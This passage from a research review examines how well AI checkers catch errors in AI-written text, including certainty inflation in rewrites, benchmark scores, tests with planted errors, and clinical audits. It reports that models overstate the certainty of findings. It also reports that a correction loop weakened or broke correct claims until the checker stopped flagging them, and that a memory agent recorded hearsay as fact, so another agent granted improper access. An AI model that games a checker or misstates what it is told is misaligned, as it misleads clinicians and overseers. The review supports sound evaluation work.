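The third instruction had the clearest effect on whether paraphrases became more or less certain. The share that became more certain fell from 26.7% to 24.6% with the first two instructions, then to 19.4% with the third. Increases and decreases were then about equally common. However, about 40% of the rewrites still differed from their originals in certainty, and understating one patient's diagnosis doesn't make up for overstating another's. The rule against copying phrases may have worked against the instruction to preserve certainty, so prompts without that rule might give better results.

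These leftover errors are the main argument for a separate check. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the right level of certainty 78% of the time when that was its only task, but when it rewrote documents without the extra instructions, it preserved the level for only 39% to 46% of the conditions it kept. Du and colleagues infer that the model can recognise uncertainty but prioritises brevity and fluency when it writes. The figures come from different tests, so the gap between them is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a model used only to check certainty could catch some of the errors it makes when writing.

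Both teams suggest checking rewrites against the source. Belem and colleagues propose generating several versions and rejecting those that change the certainty. Neither team tested whether this works.

### Possible causes

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and Belem and colleagues tested whether this explains some of the increases in certainty. When they made the models always choose the most likely next word, changes in certainty became 9% to 20% more common, and most of the additional changes were increases. Random choice therefore isn't the cause, and the models seem to produce more certain wording by default.

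Shortening partly explains the increase in certainty, since deleting "may" or "the evidence suggests" saves words. Shorter rewrites were more likely to sound more certain. But in news-style rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models still increased certainty about half the time.

Shortening a text can also remove expressions of certainty along with the hedges. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) used an older model, Qwen2, to summarise the transcripts of 74 Japanese medical videos. Words expressing doubt and words expressing certainty both became less frequent. However, they counted words across whole transcripts, so the results can't show whether any particular claim became firmer.

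Models may also have learned the conventions of different kinds of writing. Science journalists often remove hedges, and a model asked to write like one may do the same. Du and colleagues similarly suggest that training data contains many simplified texts without the original hedges. Journalistic style can't explain why certainty also changed in plain paraphrases, and neither team examined the training data.

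Another possible cause is training on people's preferences, which may reward confident writing. Belem and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that models began to favour confident wording after this kind of training. But that study used question answering, and no one has shown that the same training causes inflation in rewriting. The models' own beliefs about the claims don't appear to explain the inflation, since Belem and colleagues found no meaningful link between them.

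### Larger and newer models

Belem and colleagues also tested larger models on news-style rewriting and radiology paraphrasing. For news, the rate of changed certainty fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with Claude Opus 4.7, and from 75.3% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to 69.5% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The rate was slightly higher with GPT-5.4 than with GPT-5.4 nano (46.1% versus 44.3%).

The direction of the changes also varied by model. GPT-5.4 made 15% of the findings more certain and 31% less certain, while Gemini 3.5 Flash made 50% more certain and 20% less certain. A checker that detected only increases in certainty would miss about two-thirds of GPT-5.4's changes.

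All three sizes of Claude changed certainty at similar rates in their radiology paraphrases, between 27% and 29%. The medium-sized GPT-5.4 mini did best on this task, at 11%. It was also the judge, so it might have favoured its own writing, but the older classifier ranked the GPT models in the same order.

Neither of the two main studies included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The closest evidence on these newer models comes from Liao and colleagues, who had 12 models revise 77 paragraphs from computer science papers. When the prompt asked only for polishing, none of the models added more unsupported qualifications than the originals contained. When it asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the authors' claims and retracted another 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted almost none.

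In a related test, GPT-6 Astra softened and retracted claims about as often when asked to make a paragraph "scientifically accurate" as when asked to prepare one for peer review.

So a newer model can make a text much less certain if the user asks it to scrutinise the claims. Newer models may still inflate claims, because Liao and colleagues don't report how many claims the models strengthened. It is also unclear how often GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would change certainty in an ordinary paraphrase of a radiology report.

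### Comparison with human writers

Earlier studies cited by Belem and colleagues suggest that people exaggerate too, with media coverage inflating around 30% of scientific findings. For a more direct comparison, the researchers ran their judge on human-written news sentences about the same 397 findings. The judge flagged a change in certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44% to 75% of the five models' news-style rewrites.

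Belem and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison. The journalists had other information and other aims, whereas the models had one sentence and an instruction to rewrite it. The selection of examples may also have favoured the journalists, because the researchers used only pairs that human raters had scored at least 4 out of 5 for how closely the news sentence matched the finding. This may have excluded some of the most distorted news sentences, while the models' rewrites weren't filtered.

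*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compares AI summaries of 100 medical articles with existing human-written summaries from NEJM Journal Watch. It looks at generalised conclusions, such as turning a result about the patients in a trial into a claim about patients in general. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the AI summaries as in the human ones, which didn't differ significantly from the original articles. This kind of exaggeration is different from changed certainty, because a summary can overgeneralise without losing a hedge. The models tested, including GPT-4 Turbo and ChatGPT-4o, are now old.

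Exaggeration can also begin in the source. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* used GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly about 14,000 articles stated their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusion. In six of the eight journals, the discussion had the lowest average rating. The study used one model's ratings and one publisher's journals, but its results suggest a limit on what checkers can catch. If an abstract is firmer than the discussion, an AI summary that repeats the abstract's wording will pass a check against the abstract despite being more certain than the discussion.

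## Tests on labelled claims: how many errors checkers catch

To measure how many errors a checker catches, researchers need claims whose correct verdicts they already know. They can ask people to label AI-written claims, or they can plant errors in correct text. Labelled claims contain the mistakes that AI systems really make, but the labels are sometimes wrong and often don't record the type of mistake. Planted errors have a known type but are often easier to catch than real ones.

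### The main benchmark

LLM-AggreFact, the main public benchmark for this task, combines 11 datasets. Each item has a claim, one or more documents, and a yes-or-no label for whether the documents support the claim. Expert annotators supplied the labels, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. The test set has 29,320 claims, including sentences from news summaries, parts of long answers to questions, and Wikipedia sentences paired with the sources they cite. Do Rosario and Atef explain that a true claim counts as unsupported if the document doesn't establish it, so the benchmark measures faithfulness to the document.

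The leaderboard calculates a checker's balanced accuracy on each of 11 datasets and averages the results, so that the largest dataset, RAGTruth, with 16,371 claims, doesn't dominate the score. Pooling all the claims can give a very different score. When Do Rosario and Atef scored the decision model Jev on their 495 claims, averaging by dataset gave 73.3% and pooling the same verdicts gave 79.3%.

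On 15 November 2026, the best average on the leaderboard was 79.45%, from Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max. Cloudflare's Clef scored 79.0%, Perplexity's Decider v1.2 and TypeSafe's Jev both scored 78.7%, and Liquid AI's d1-ultra scored 78.5%. All five are decision models. Hobbs and Hinson ran GauntletScore, their panel of judges, on the same test claims and got 79.51%.

These differences are too small to show which checker is best. Hobbs and Hinson's 95% interval for GauntletScore runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, which is twice as wide as the gap between first and fifth place on the leaderboard. The ranking can depend on a single claim. One of the datasets, AggreFact-CNN, has only 57 unsupported claims, so catching one more raises a checker's overall average by 0.08 points, which is more than GauntletScore's 0.06-point lead over nimble-v4-max. Without AggreFact-CNN in the average, nimble-v4-max would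 lead by 0.8 points.

Changing the test can also affect scores more than changing the checker. The same version of Jev scored 78.7% on the leaderboard and 73.3% in a test by Do Rosario and Atef, who wrote their own instructions and used claims from the benchmark's development set. The test labels are public, so the training data for any of these models may have included some of them.

The datasets differ much more than the leading checkers do. All six systems scored about 60% on ExpertQA, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, and 90% to 92% on their best dataset. GauntletScore's results on seven of the datasets show how its errors vary:

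| Dataset | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | 96% | 85% | 91% |
| LFQA | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| RAGTruth | 85% | 91% | 88% |
| WiCE | 71% | 93% | 82% |
| AggreFact-CNN | 95% | 58% | 76% |
| TofuEval-MediaS | 91% | 58% | 75% |
| ExpertQA | 61% | 60% | 60% |

The system was too strict on WiCE, which contains the Wikipedia sentences, and rejected 29% of the supported claims. It was too lenient on AggreFact-CNN, where it missed 42% of the unsupported ones.

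AggreFact-CNN is the closest of these to a hospital summary that drops one "possibly", because it pairs long articles with summaries of several sentences that are mostly right. GauntletScore caught 33 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while one of its decision models, Reader A, caught 21 when it judged each summary as a whole. Hobbs and Hinson used AI agents to examine the 15 summaries that GauntletScore got right and Reader A got wrong, and found that in eight of them, reading one sentence at a time had isolated a single wrong detail.

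### Wrong flags when errors are rare

GauntletScore's two fast readers, Readers A and B, each accepted about 89% of supported claims and caught about 67% of unsupported ones when working alone. If one of them checked 1,000 claims, of which 50 lacked support, it would catch about 34 of the 50. It would also wrongly flag 11% of the 950 supported claims, or about 105, so only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

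If 200 of the 1,000 claims lack support, the same reader catches about 134 and wrongly flags 88, so 60% of its flags are right. It misses the other 66, which make up 8.5% of the claims it accepts, compared with about 2% in the first case. A checker therefore looks more useful to its reviewers when the assistant makes more mistakes, even though it also misses more mistakes.

RAGTruth shows the same effect with real labels. Only 8% of its claims lack support. GauntletScore has a balanced accuracy of 88% on it, but the published rates imply about 1,150 correct flags and 2,280 wrong ones, so only about a third of GauntletScore's flags were right.

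When errors are rare, even a low false-alarm rate matters, and measuring it takes many correct examples. *MedPhysBench* (2026), which tests language models on medical physics calculations, has 150 correct calculations and 150 with planted errors in its test set. According to the paper, real errors are rare by the time a calculation reaches a clinical check. A checker that raised no false alarms on the 150 correct calculations could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 2%. If one calculation in 100 contained an error, that rate would produce about two false alarms for every real error.

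### Requiring two readers to agree

GauntletScore counts a contradiction only if two readers report it. To measure the effect on its errors, Hobbs and Hinson compared it with each reader alone on 2,992 claims, about the same number from each dataset. Reader C is the slower general language model in the panel. The last three columns below apply the measured rates to 1,000 claims, 50 of them unsupported:

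| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Errors caught | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 34 | 100 | 25% |
| Reader B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 33 | 105 | 24% |
| Reader C | 79.7% | 79.5% | 40 | 193 | 17% |
| GauntletScore | 82.5% | 77.5% | 39 | 166 | 19% |

Compared with Reader C, GauntletScore would raise 27 fewer wrong flags and miss one more error. With 200 unsupported claims, it would raise 22 fewer wrong flags and miss four more errors. GauntletScore is therefore a better choice when errors are rare, unless a hospital would accept dozens of wrong flags to avoid missing one error.

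Hobbs and Hinson argue that wrong flags waste experts' time and teach people to ignore the checker. They attribute the trade-off to the two-reader rule, but they compared the whole system with Reader C instead of with a version of the system without the rule. Reader C also judged each claim as a whole, while the system checked the claim's parts, which may explain some of the difference.

Reader A has a lower balanced accuracy than GauntletScore on this sample (78.7% versus 80.0%), but it would give reviewers 66 fewer wrong flags and miss about five more errors. A buyer who compared only balanced accuracy wouldn't see this difference. Do Rosario and Atef found something similar with Jev and GPT-6 Astra, which had almost the same balanced accuracy but gave different verdicts on 15% of the claims.

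### Problems with the labels

A checker's measured error rate also depends on whether the labels use "hallucination" to mean unfaithful to the source or factually untrue. Of the 900 answers labelled for factual correctness in a study by Valjakka and colleagues, 499 were correct. GPT-5.4 flagged 381 of those 499 when told to check faithfulness to a brief reference answer, and 76 when told to check factual correctness.

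The second set of instructions also made GPT-5.4 miss 47 errors instead of four, but its overall agreement with the human labels still improved greatly. Claude Opus 4.7's wrong flags fell much less, from 84 to 54, apparently because it had interpreted the first instructions less strictly.

Most of the correct answers that the judge wrongly flagged contained correct details that the reference answer didn't include. In a follow-up test, the researchers removed these details from some of the answers, and the share of correct answers that the judge flagged fell from 53% to 23%.

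These flags counted as errors only because the labels recorded whether each claim was true, rather than whether the source supported it. A test with such labels could make a good faithfulness checker look useless. LLM-AggreFact avoids this mismatch, but a company that tests a checker on its own labelled examples would have to tell its annotators to judge whether the source supports each claim.

People disagree about some claims even when the rule is clear. Valjakka and colleagues had a second person label 300 of the answers, and the two annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Labels for certainty are likely to be much less consistent. When Belem and colleagues asked people which of two sentences sounded more certain, agreement was only about 0.25 on a similar scale. A single yes-or-no label for a change from "possible" to "likely" could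 therefore depend largely on who gave it.

### Tests with planted errors

Shueh and colleagues tested all the checks in DIASENTINEL, their diabetes system, by planting errors, so they knew where each error was and what kind it was. Four fixed rules compare a report's risk score, measurements, trends and guideline citations with the stored data. For each rule, the researchers made three faulty reports and three correct ones. The rules caught all 12 errors and raised no false alarms.

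Catching all 12 errors is a good result, but the test was very small. Rules that catch only 78% of such errors would still catch all 12 about one time in twenty.

A language model in the same system checks whether guideline passages support the report's recommendations. Shueh and colleagues tested it on 20 supported claims and 20 unsupported ones. It accepted all the supported claims and caught 16 of the unsupported ones. With so few examples, its true detection rate could be between about 56% and 94%. The model gave the same verdicts in three runs, which shows that it is consistent but adds no evidence of accuracy.

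In three of the four misses, the model had answered "uncertain", which the system treats as a pass. Flagging those answers would have raised the number caught to 19, but it might also have wrongly flagged supported claims. In the fourth miss, the unsupported claim shared numbers with the guideline passage, which misled the model. Shueh and colleagues acknowledge that their handmade errors don't reflect the kinds or frequency of errors in a working hospital.

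In a much larger test, fixed rules also did better at catching errors that a program can define exactly. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) planted 553 faults in research claims and gave the same recorded evidence to a rule-based program and language-model judges. The program found every fault, while a judge working alone found 62%. A judge with a calculator found 58%, but it scored lower because it failed to complete some cases. On the cases both judges completed, the one with the calculator found slightly more faults.

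High scores on planted errors don't guarantee similar scores on real ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) studies a system that answers questions by searching a database and withholds answers it rates as unreliable. The researchers planted 60 examples of each of eight kinds of error. The system withheld every error its fixed checks were meant to catch, and 70% to 90% of those it left to a language-model judge. But it withheld only 44% of the wrong answers the AI had produced on its own.

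Even the results for planted errors overstated how well the system detected errors, because it also withheld at least a third of the same answers before the researchers changed them. If a test counts only how many faulty answers a system blocks, the system can score well by blocking answers indiscriminately.

Bai and colleagues' results suggest a similar gap between accuracy on planted errors and on real ones. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 90% on their planted errors but 77% on FRANK, a collection of AI-written summaries whose errors people had labelled. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 89% to 78%. The two collections also differ in other ways, which may explain part of the drop.

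### Tests of changed certainty

The main benchmarks don't report certainty errors separately. LLM-AggreFact's labels record only whether a document supports a claim, so readers can't tell from its scores how many lost hedges a checker catches. Bai and colleagues sort errors by type, but they group forecasts restated as facts with wrong relations between things.

A checker could therefore do well on LLM-AggreFact and still be poor at detecting claims that overstate the source's certainty. If claims that dropped a hedge made up 5% of the unsupported claims in each dataset, a checker that missed all of them would score at most 2.5 points lower in balanced accuracy than one that caught them all.

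Belem and colleagues ran the most direct test so far on an early version of their comparison method. It caught 91% of strengthened findings and wrongly flagged 9% of neutral paraphrases as more certain. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 rewritten findings had inflated certainty, the method would catch about 46 and wrongly flag about 86 others, so about a third of its flags for inflation would be correct. If 200 findings were inflated, 72% of those flags would be correct.

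#### From "must" to "should"

The largest related test, *INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026), planted 5,332 errors in translations of farm machinery manuals in 24 languages. In 756 cases, the error changed "must" to "should" or "may". These 756 errors affect how binding an instruction is rather than how probable a claim is, but like many changes in certainty, they alter one small word and leave the topic the same.

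Oksanen tested EuroLLM-1.7B, a small open model, before and after training it on 9,032 planted errors and 8,263 correct translations from other manuals. The table shows the share of each type of error that it caught:

| Planted error | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| "Must" weakened to "should" or "may" | 20% | 96% |
| Negation removed | 28% | 98% |
| Word replaced by its opposite | 17% | 93% |
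| Condition removed, such as "after cleaning" | 3% | 97% |
| Number changed | 26% | 85% |
| Unit changed | 15% | 62% |

Before training, the model flagged about as many unaltered translations as faulty ones, so its performance was close to chance. After training, it flagged only 3% of the unaltered ones. Training helped it detect weakened obligations, but it learned particular kinds of change better than the general task of comparing two texts. For example, it never flagged a change from "Nm", a unit of torque, to "N", a unit of force. Its training examples had covered other pairs of units.

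The high scores also didn't carry over to real translations. The trained model caught 96% of planted weakenings, but it flagged 20 of 500 unaltered Finnish passages, and Oksanen found a real difference in only one of those 20. Its precision was therefore 5% in text where real errors were rare. Ten of the wrong flags came from the Finnish word "tulee", a normal way to express an obligation, which the model interpreted as "should".

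The planted errors may also have been easier than average. Oksanen kept a planted change in wording only if Clef, the decision model, classified it as the intended change. In a sample of 30 changes that Clef had rejected, 26 were valid errors.

Clef, which ranks second on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, did badly at finding weakened obligations when it wasn't told what to look for. Oksanen had it compare English instructions with versions translated back from the altered text and judge whether the meaning was the same. It labelled most pairs of "must" and "should" as the same, and agreed with Oksanen's own verdicts in only 44% of 18 cases. The sample is tiny, and the benchmark tests whether a source supports a claim, which is a different task from judging whether two texts have the same meaning. Still, the result suggests that a high leaderboard score is poor evidence that a checker detects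 small changes in the strength of an obligation.

#### From hearsay to fact

*FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) studies what happens when an AI assistant stores part of a conversation in its memory. In one example, the assistant stores "someone said Alice was promoted this morning" as a dated statement that Alice now has administrator status. The stored version seems more certain because it no longer shows that the claim was hearsay. Another AI agent then reads it and gives Alice access she shouldn't have.

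Kwon's checker uses lists of words to find what a rewrite has dropped. Kwon tested the lists on sentences in which other researchers had marked the relevant words. The lists found 94% of explicit negations but only 66% of hedges and 49% of phrases that attribute a claim to someone. English has few common words for denying something but many ways to signal doubt, such as "my sense is".

Adding more words to the list helped very little on new examples. Kwon wrote a set of unusual hedges and attributions, then added 40 terms to catch them, which raised the share caught from 25% to 92%. On a second set, written after the additions, the expanded list caught 14%. Further additions from other collections raised this to 29% (four of 14 cases). Developers who test a word list on the examples they used to build it will greatly overestimate how well it works.

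A language model recognised more hedges. On 200 sentences, the word list found 62% and Claude Haiku 4.5 found 79%, with almost the same precision. But this task only required the model to find a hedge in one sentence. Comparing a memory with its source was harder, as Kwon found in two small tests:

| Test | Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 real memories, 20 of them misleading | Word lists | 73% | 95% |
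| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 50% |
| 46 examples with unusual wording, 26 of them misleading | Word lists | 100% | 58% |
| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 92% |

The models did well when the wording was unusual but missed at least half of the misleading real memories. Judging by their explanations, they often approved a memory because it kept the "core fact", even though it had lost the hedge or the source of the claim. Kwon asked them whether the memory would mislead a later reader but didn't mention hedges. Asking about certainty, as Belem and colleagues do, might have caught more.

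These results depend on one person's judgement of a small number of examples. When Kwon relabelled 40 memories from another collection without seeing the first labels, only 70% of the new labels matched the first ones.

That other collection came from business emails, where certainty errors were rare. Of 29 memories Kwon judged bad, 27 contained wrong, invented or inferred claims, and only two had lost a hedge, a source or a limit on the claim's scope. In conversations designed to contain hearsay, 11 of 20 bad memories had lost one of these. Only about a third of the word lists' flags on the emails were right, mainly because the dropped hedges and attributions were usually harmless.

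## Human audits of checkers' decisions

In an audit, researchers run a checker on text that an AI assistant has written, and people review what the checker flagged or accepted, instead of starting from a set of labelled claims. Audits are rare because they take a lot of expert time, but they show how a checker handles the errors that assistants make on their own, at the rate they make them.

### The cardiology audit

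Masimov and colleagues audited all 606 flags that a checker raised on its first pass through a set of medical answers. They used 160 questions about four European cardiology guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. A hundred were about applying a guideline to a described patient, and the other 60 were about facts such as a treatment threshold.

GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences. GPT-4.1-mini, an older and cheaper model, split the answer into claims, compared each one with five passages from the guidelines, and labeled it supported, refuted or unverifiable. The system flagged only the refuted claims, and GPT-5.4 rewrote them in up to three attempts.

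Unlike an assistant that summarises a document it can read, GPT-5.4 had no guideline to consult, so its errors came from faulty recall rather than careless rewriting. The checker still had to compare a claim with a passage.

The researchers tried four ways of searching the guidelines. One used large passages, and another used small ones that kept each recommendation separate. The other two also used small passages, but one searched only the relevant guideline and the other only the relevant section. They ran each set-up three times because the models' output varies, which gave 1,920 checked answers.

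| Search | Flags | Flags on real errors | Precision | Recall, one run | Recall, three runs combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7% | 35.6% | 71% |
| Small passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% | 37.9% | 71% |
| Small passages, right guideline | 157 | 71 | 45.2% | 37.9% | 73% |
| Small passages, right section | 154 | 78 | 50.6% | 41.2% | 80% |

Only about half of the flags pointed to real errors. The narrowest search did best, but with about 150 flags per set-up, a six-point difference could be due to chance. That search also had an advantage because the researchers knew which section each question came from. A checker that reads only the source an assistant cites would have a similar advantage.

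### What the wrong flags were

The audit sorted the flags into four groups:

| Finding | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The guideline contradicts the claim | 284 | 47% |
| The guideline agrees with the claim | 235 | 39% |
| Another source supports the claim, and the guideline doesn't contradict it | 50 | 8% |
| The claim matches a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6% |

Masimov and colleagues count only the first group as real errors. This is a little harsh for a guardian agent that checks faithfulness, because a claim that follows an old version of a guideline doesn't match the current one and should be flagged. Counting the 37 version mismatches as correct flags raises overall precision from 47% to 53%. The 50 claims that rely on another source are also unsupported, although the checker should have called them unverifiable instead of refuted. Counting those as well raises it to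 61%. The other 235 flags were mistakes, because the guideline agreed with the claim.

Some of those 235 labels may be wrong. A practising internist reviewed the claims that the first round of auditing had marked as real errors and moved a few to another group. The internist didn't review the claims marked as checker mistakes, so this review could only lower the measured precision. When the researchers gave the 235 claims to GPT-5.4 as a second checker, it also judged 113 of them refuted. The researchers suggest re-examining those cases.

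The 606 flags covered 160 distinct claims, because the same claim could appear in several runs and set-ups. Of these claims, 59 were real errors. Claims flagged in all four set-ups were real errors 56% of the time, compared with 26% for claims flagged in only one.

### Errors in the strength of a recommendation

Of the 59 distinct errors, 25 were wrong numbers, such as a changed threshold or dose. Another 14 changed the strength or logic of a recommendation, such as turning "should be considered" into "is recommended". A doctor would read that change as making an optional treatment standard care. Eight errors gave the wrong class of recommendation or level of evidence, six applied a statement to the wrong group of patients, and six cited a part of the guideline for something it doesn't contain.

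So about a quarter of the errors were similar to changes in certainty. These 14 errors include recommendations that GPT-5.4 made too strong, too weak or reversed, and the study doesn't give separate counts for each. Some of the eight errors in class or evidence level may also have changed a recommendation's strength, since the guidelines grade strength by formal class.

GPT-5.4 may have overstated recommendations partly because its instructions included "Do not hedge or add disclaimers". The researchers included that line because they worried that hedged wording would help errors get past the checker. An assistant without that instruction might overstate recommendations less often.

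Formal grades also make these errors easier to catch. If a guideline grades a treatment as "should be considered", a claim that it "is recommended" contradicts the guideline, because the two phrases belong to different grades. A claim of "pneumonia" doesn't contradict a radiologist's "possibly pneumonia" in the same way, so this system, which flags only refuted claims, would probably not flag the firmer claim.

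### Repeated runs

In a single run, the checker flagged between 35.6% and 41.2% of the 59 known errors. Combining the flags from three runs raised this to between 71% and 80%. Of the errors caught in at least one of the three runs, the checker flagged about 12% in every run and more than half in just one.

The improvement is about what we would expect if the runs were independent. If each run independently has a 41.2% chance of catching an error, the chance that at least one of three runs catches it is 1 − 0.588³, or 80%. A third run would add much less if the runs kept missing the same errors.

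However, GPT-5.4 seems to have written a new answer for each run. Some of the 59 errors may therefore have been absent from some runs, where the checker couldn't have flagged them. For the same reason, the study doesn't show how much a company would gain by running a checker three times on the same text. Three runs cost only a few cents more per answer, but the company would also get the wrong flags from all three.

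A more basic limit on these recall figures is that the researchers found the 59 errors by auditing claims that at least one of the four set-ups had flagged. The four together therefore necessarily caught all 59. If all four missed other errors, true recall is lower than these figures.

### Errors among the accepted claims

To estimate what the checker missed, Masimov and colleagues took 300 claims that it had accepted and had a second checker, GPT-5.4, judge them with the same passages and instructions. Its verdict differed from the first checker's on 11 claims. The internist then reviewed those 11 and 89 of the other 289, without seeing either checker's verdict.

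Three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong (27.3%), compared with two of the 89 others (2.2%). Because the sample included every disputed claim but only some of the rest, the researchers weighted the two rates by how common each group was:

miss rate = (289/300 × 2/89) + (11/300 × 3/11) = 3.2%

With so few errors, the true rate could be from 0.7% to 6.7%. All five missed errors were small changes to the guideline's content. One raised a recommendation from Class IIa to Class I, the strongest class, and two misstated the same heart-rate threshold as 175 beats per minute instead of 170.

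At a miss rate of 3.2%, about 452 of the 14,274 claims the checker accepted would be wrong. It correctly flagged another 284, so on these figures it caught about 39% of all errors, although the share could be anywhere from 23% to 75% because the miss rate is uncertain. This estimate is close to the single-run recall in the table, but it also includes errors that no run flagged. It is rough because the internist judged whether claims were clinically correct, which isn't quite the same as whether they matched the guideline.

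The second checker's disagreements can help a reviewer choose which claims to check. Among 1,000 accepted claims, it would dispute about 37, and 10 of those claims would be wrong. A reviewer who checked those 37 would find an error in about one in four, compared with about one in 30 for accepted claims picked at random.

But the reviewer would never see the other 963 claims, which would contain about 22 errors, two-thirds of the total. Masimov and colleagues suggest that a second checker could catch most of the remaining errors, because it refuted three of the five errors the internist found and called a fourth unverifiable. The five aren't typical of missed errors, though, because the sample deliberately included every disputed claim.

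A second checker can also reduce wrong flags. If the system had kept only the flags that both checkers agreed on, 383 of the 606 would have remained, and precision would have risen from 47% to 61%. But the system would also have dropped 50 of the 284 correct flags and so missed more errors, as with GauntletScore's two-reader rule.

*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, a study of AI summaries of cancer research, used a panel of five language models that voted on claims. As more models checked a claim, the panel accepted fewer of the claims that human experts had rejected. Its verdicts matched the experts' best when four of the five models had to accept a claim.

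The two checkers in the cardiology study agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.505). A second checker is useful only if it sometimes disagrees with the first. One of the checkers, GPT-5.4, had also written the answers, so it may have repeated its own mistakes when checking them. A model from another company might have disputed more of the wrong claims.

### How correction does harm

When the checker flags a claim, GPT-5.4 receives the claim and the checker's reason, with an instruction to fix that problem and keep everything else. If the claim was already correct, GPT-5.4 may change a threshold to a wrong value or weaken the sentence until the checker stops flagging it.

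The table compares what happened to the 59 real errors and to the 75 distinct claims that the checker had flagged even though the guideline agreed with them:

| Outcome after rewriting | Real errors | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened or narrowed | 8 | 17 |
| Made wrong, or wrong in a new way | 4 | 15 |
| Left unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still flagged after the last attempt | 6 | 8 |
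| Different outcomes in different runs or set-ups | 2 | 5 |

Rewriting fixed about two-thirds of the real errors but made one in five of the correct claims wrong. It also weakened or narrowed 17 correct claims, so a guardian agent meant to preserve certainty can reduce it. Results were better for outdated claims, as six of the eight distinct claims that followed another version of a guideline ended up correct.

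In 85% to 95% of cases, the loop stopped because the checker flagged nothing. The checker may have missed errors in the new versions, so these figures don't show how many answers were correct.

The checker still flagged 76 claims in the final answers. Of these, 27 had never been wrong and 49 were errors. Correction had introduced 17 of the 49 errors (35%), and most of the rest were original errors that the rewriting hadn't fixed. A more accurate checker would have prevented some of the damage. GPT-5.4, as the second checker, would not have flagged 20 of the 44 claims involved in harmful corrections.

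The 49 errors were spread over 32 of the 1,920 final answers, so Masimov and colleagues report genuine errors in 1.7% of answers. They describe the fall from 284 errors as roughly tenfold, but this compares a number of claims with a number of answers. The number of claims with errors fell about sixfold, from 284 to 49.

The 1.7% also covers only errors that the checker was still flagging at the end. Each answer had about seven accepted claims. If 3.2% of those were wrong, and the errors were spread at random, about one answer in five would contain an error that the checker had missed. With the estimated 452 missed errors added to both totals, correction reduced the number of errors by about a third, from about 736 to 501. A doctor therefore shouldn't assume that 98.3% of the final answers were free of errors.

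Corrections can do harm, which is a good reason to have a person review flags before anyone changes the text. A reviewer who sees that the claim matches the guideline can dismiss the flag, though the review takes some time.

### Checking hospital summaries against patient records

Two other studies compared checkers with clinicians and reported much higher figures than the cardiology audit. They measured agreement over all claims, while the audit measured the share of flags that were right.

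In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested a checker on two accounts of each of 100 patients' hospital stays. A doctor had written one at the time, and Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, wrote the other from the patient's notes. The researchers split each account both into sentences and into single claims, which gave 13,290 statements. The same Llama model then compared each statement with facts from the patient's record and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Not Addressed".

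Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement, which took 1,618 hours in total. The researchers used the majority label as the standard and had further clinicians settle the 478 statements on which all three disagreed. The table shows the checker's best results:

| Text | Agreement between clinicians | Checker's agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% |
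| AI-written, sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |
| Doctor-written, single claims | 73.3% | about 65% |
| Doctor-written, sentences | 66.6% | about 67% |

Both the clinicians and the checker had more trouble with the doctors' own accounts. The doctors had drawn on conversations and on notes from other wards, which the researchers' records didn't include. The checker often labelled such statements "Not Supported" when the clinicians chose "Not Addressed". When the researchers merged those two labels, the checker's agreement with the clinicians rose to about 79%.

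Chung and colleagues conclude that the checker may be better than the average clinician at this task, but their comparison favours the checker. They measure how often the checker agrees with the clinicians' majority vote, but how often the clinicians agree with each other. When three clinicians split two to one, only one pair in three agrees, yet two of the three clinicians match the majority. Ignoring cases where all three differed, the 88.5% agreement between pairs on single claims means that clinicians matched the majority about 94% of the time on average. The equivalent for sentences is about 92%. These figures favour the clinicians somewhat, because each clinician's vote helped to decide the majority. The checker therefore seems to have been about as good as a clinician on sentences and perhaps a little worse on single claims.

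In the set-up that worked best for single claims, agreement on the AI-written accounts rose from 70.9% when the checker could read five facts from the record to 88.8% when it could read 50. The cardiology checker read only five passages for each claim. It might also have done better with more, although its passages were longer than Chung and colleagues' facts.

The order of the evidence could also change a verdict. One claim was that a patient's confusion came from taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. In the patient's notes, a nurse had recorded the mix-up, while doctors had attributed the confusion to infection. When the most relevant facts came first, the checker labelled the claim "Not Supported". When the same facts were in date order, it labelled it "Supported" because the patient had taken Ambien, although none of the facts established that the drug caused the confusion.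 The order made little difference to the overall results, but a reviewer who saw only one of these verdicts wouldn't know that reordering the facts could change it.

The study appeared in the journal NEJM AI in December 2025. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) released a final version of the data as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*. It has 13,070 statements and adds verdicts from other models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. Other researchers can therefore compare new checkers with the same clinicians.

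### Checking medical answers against web sources

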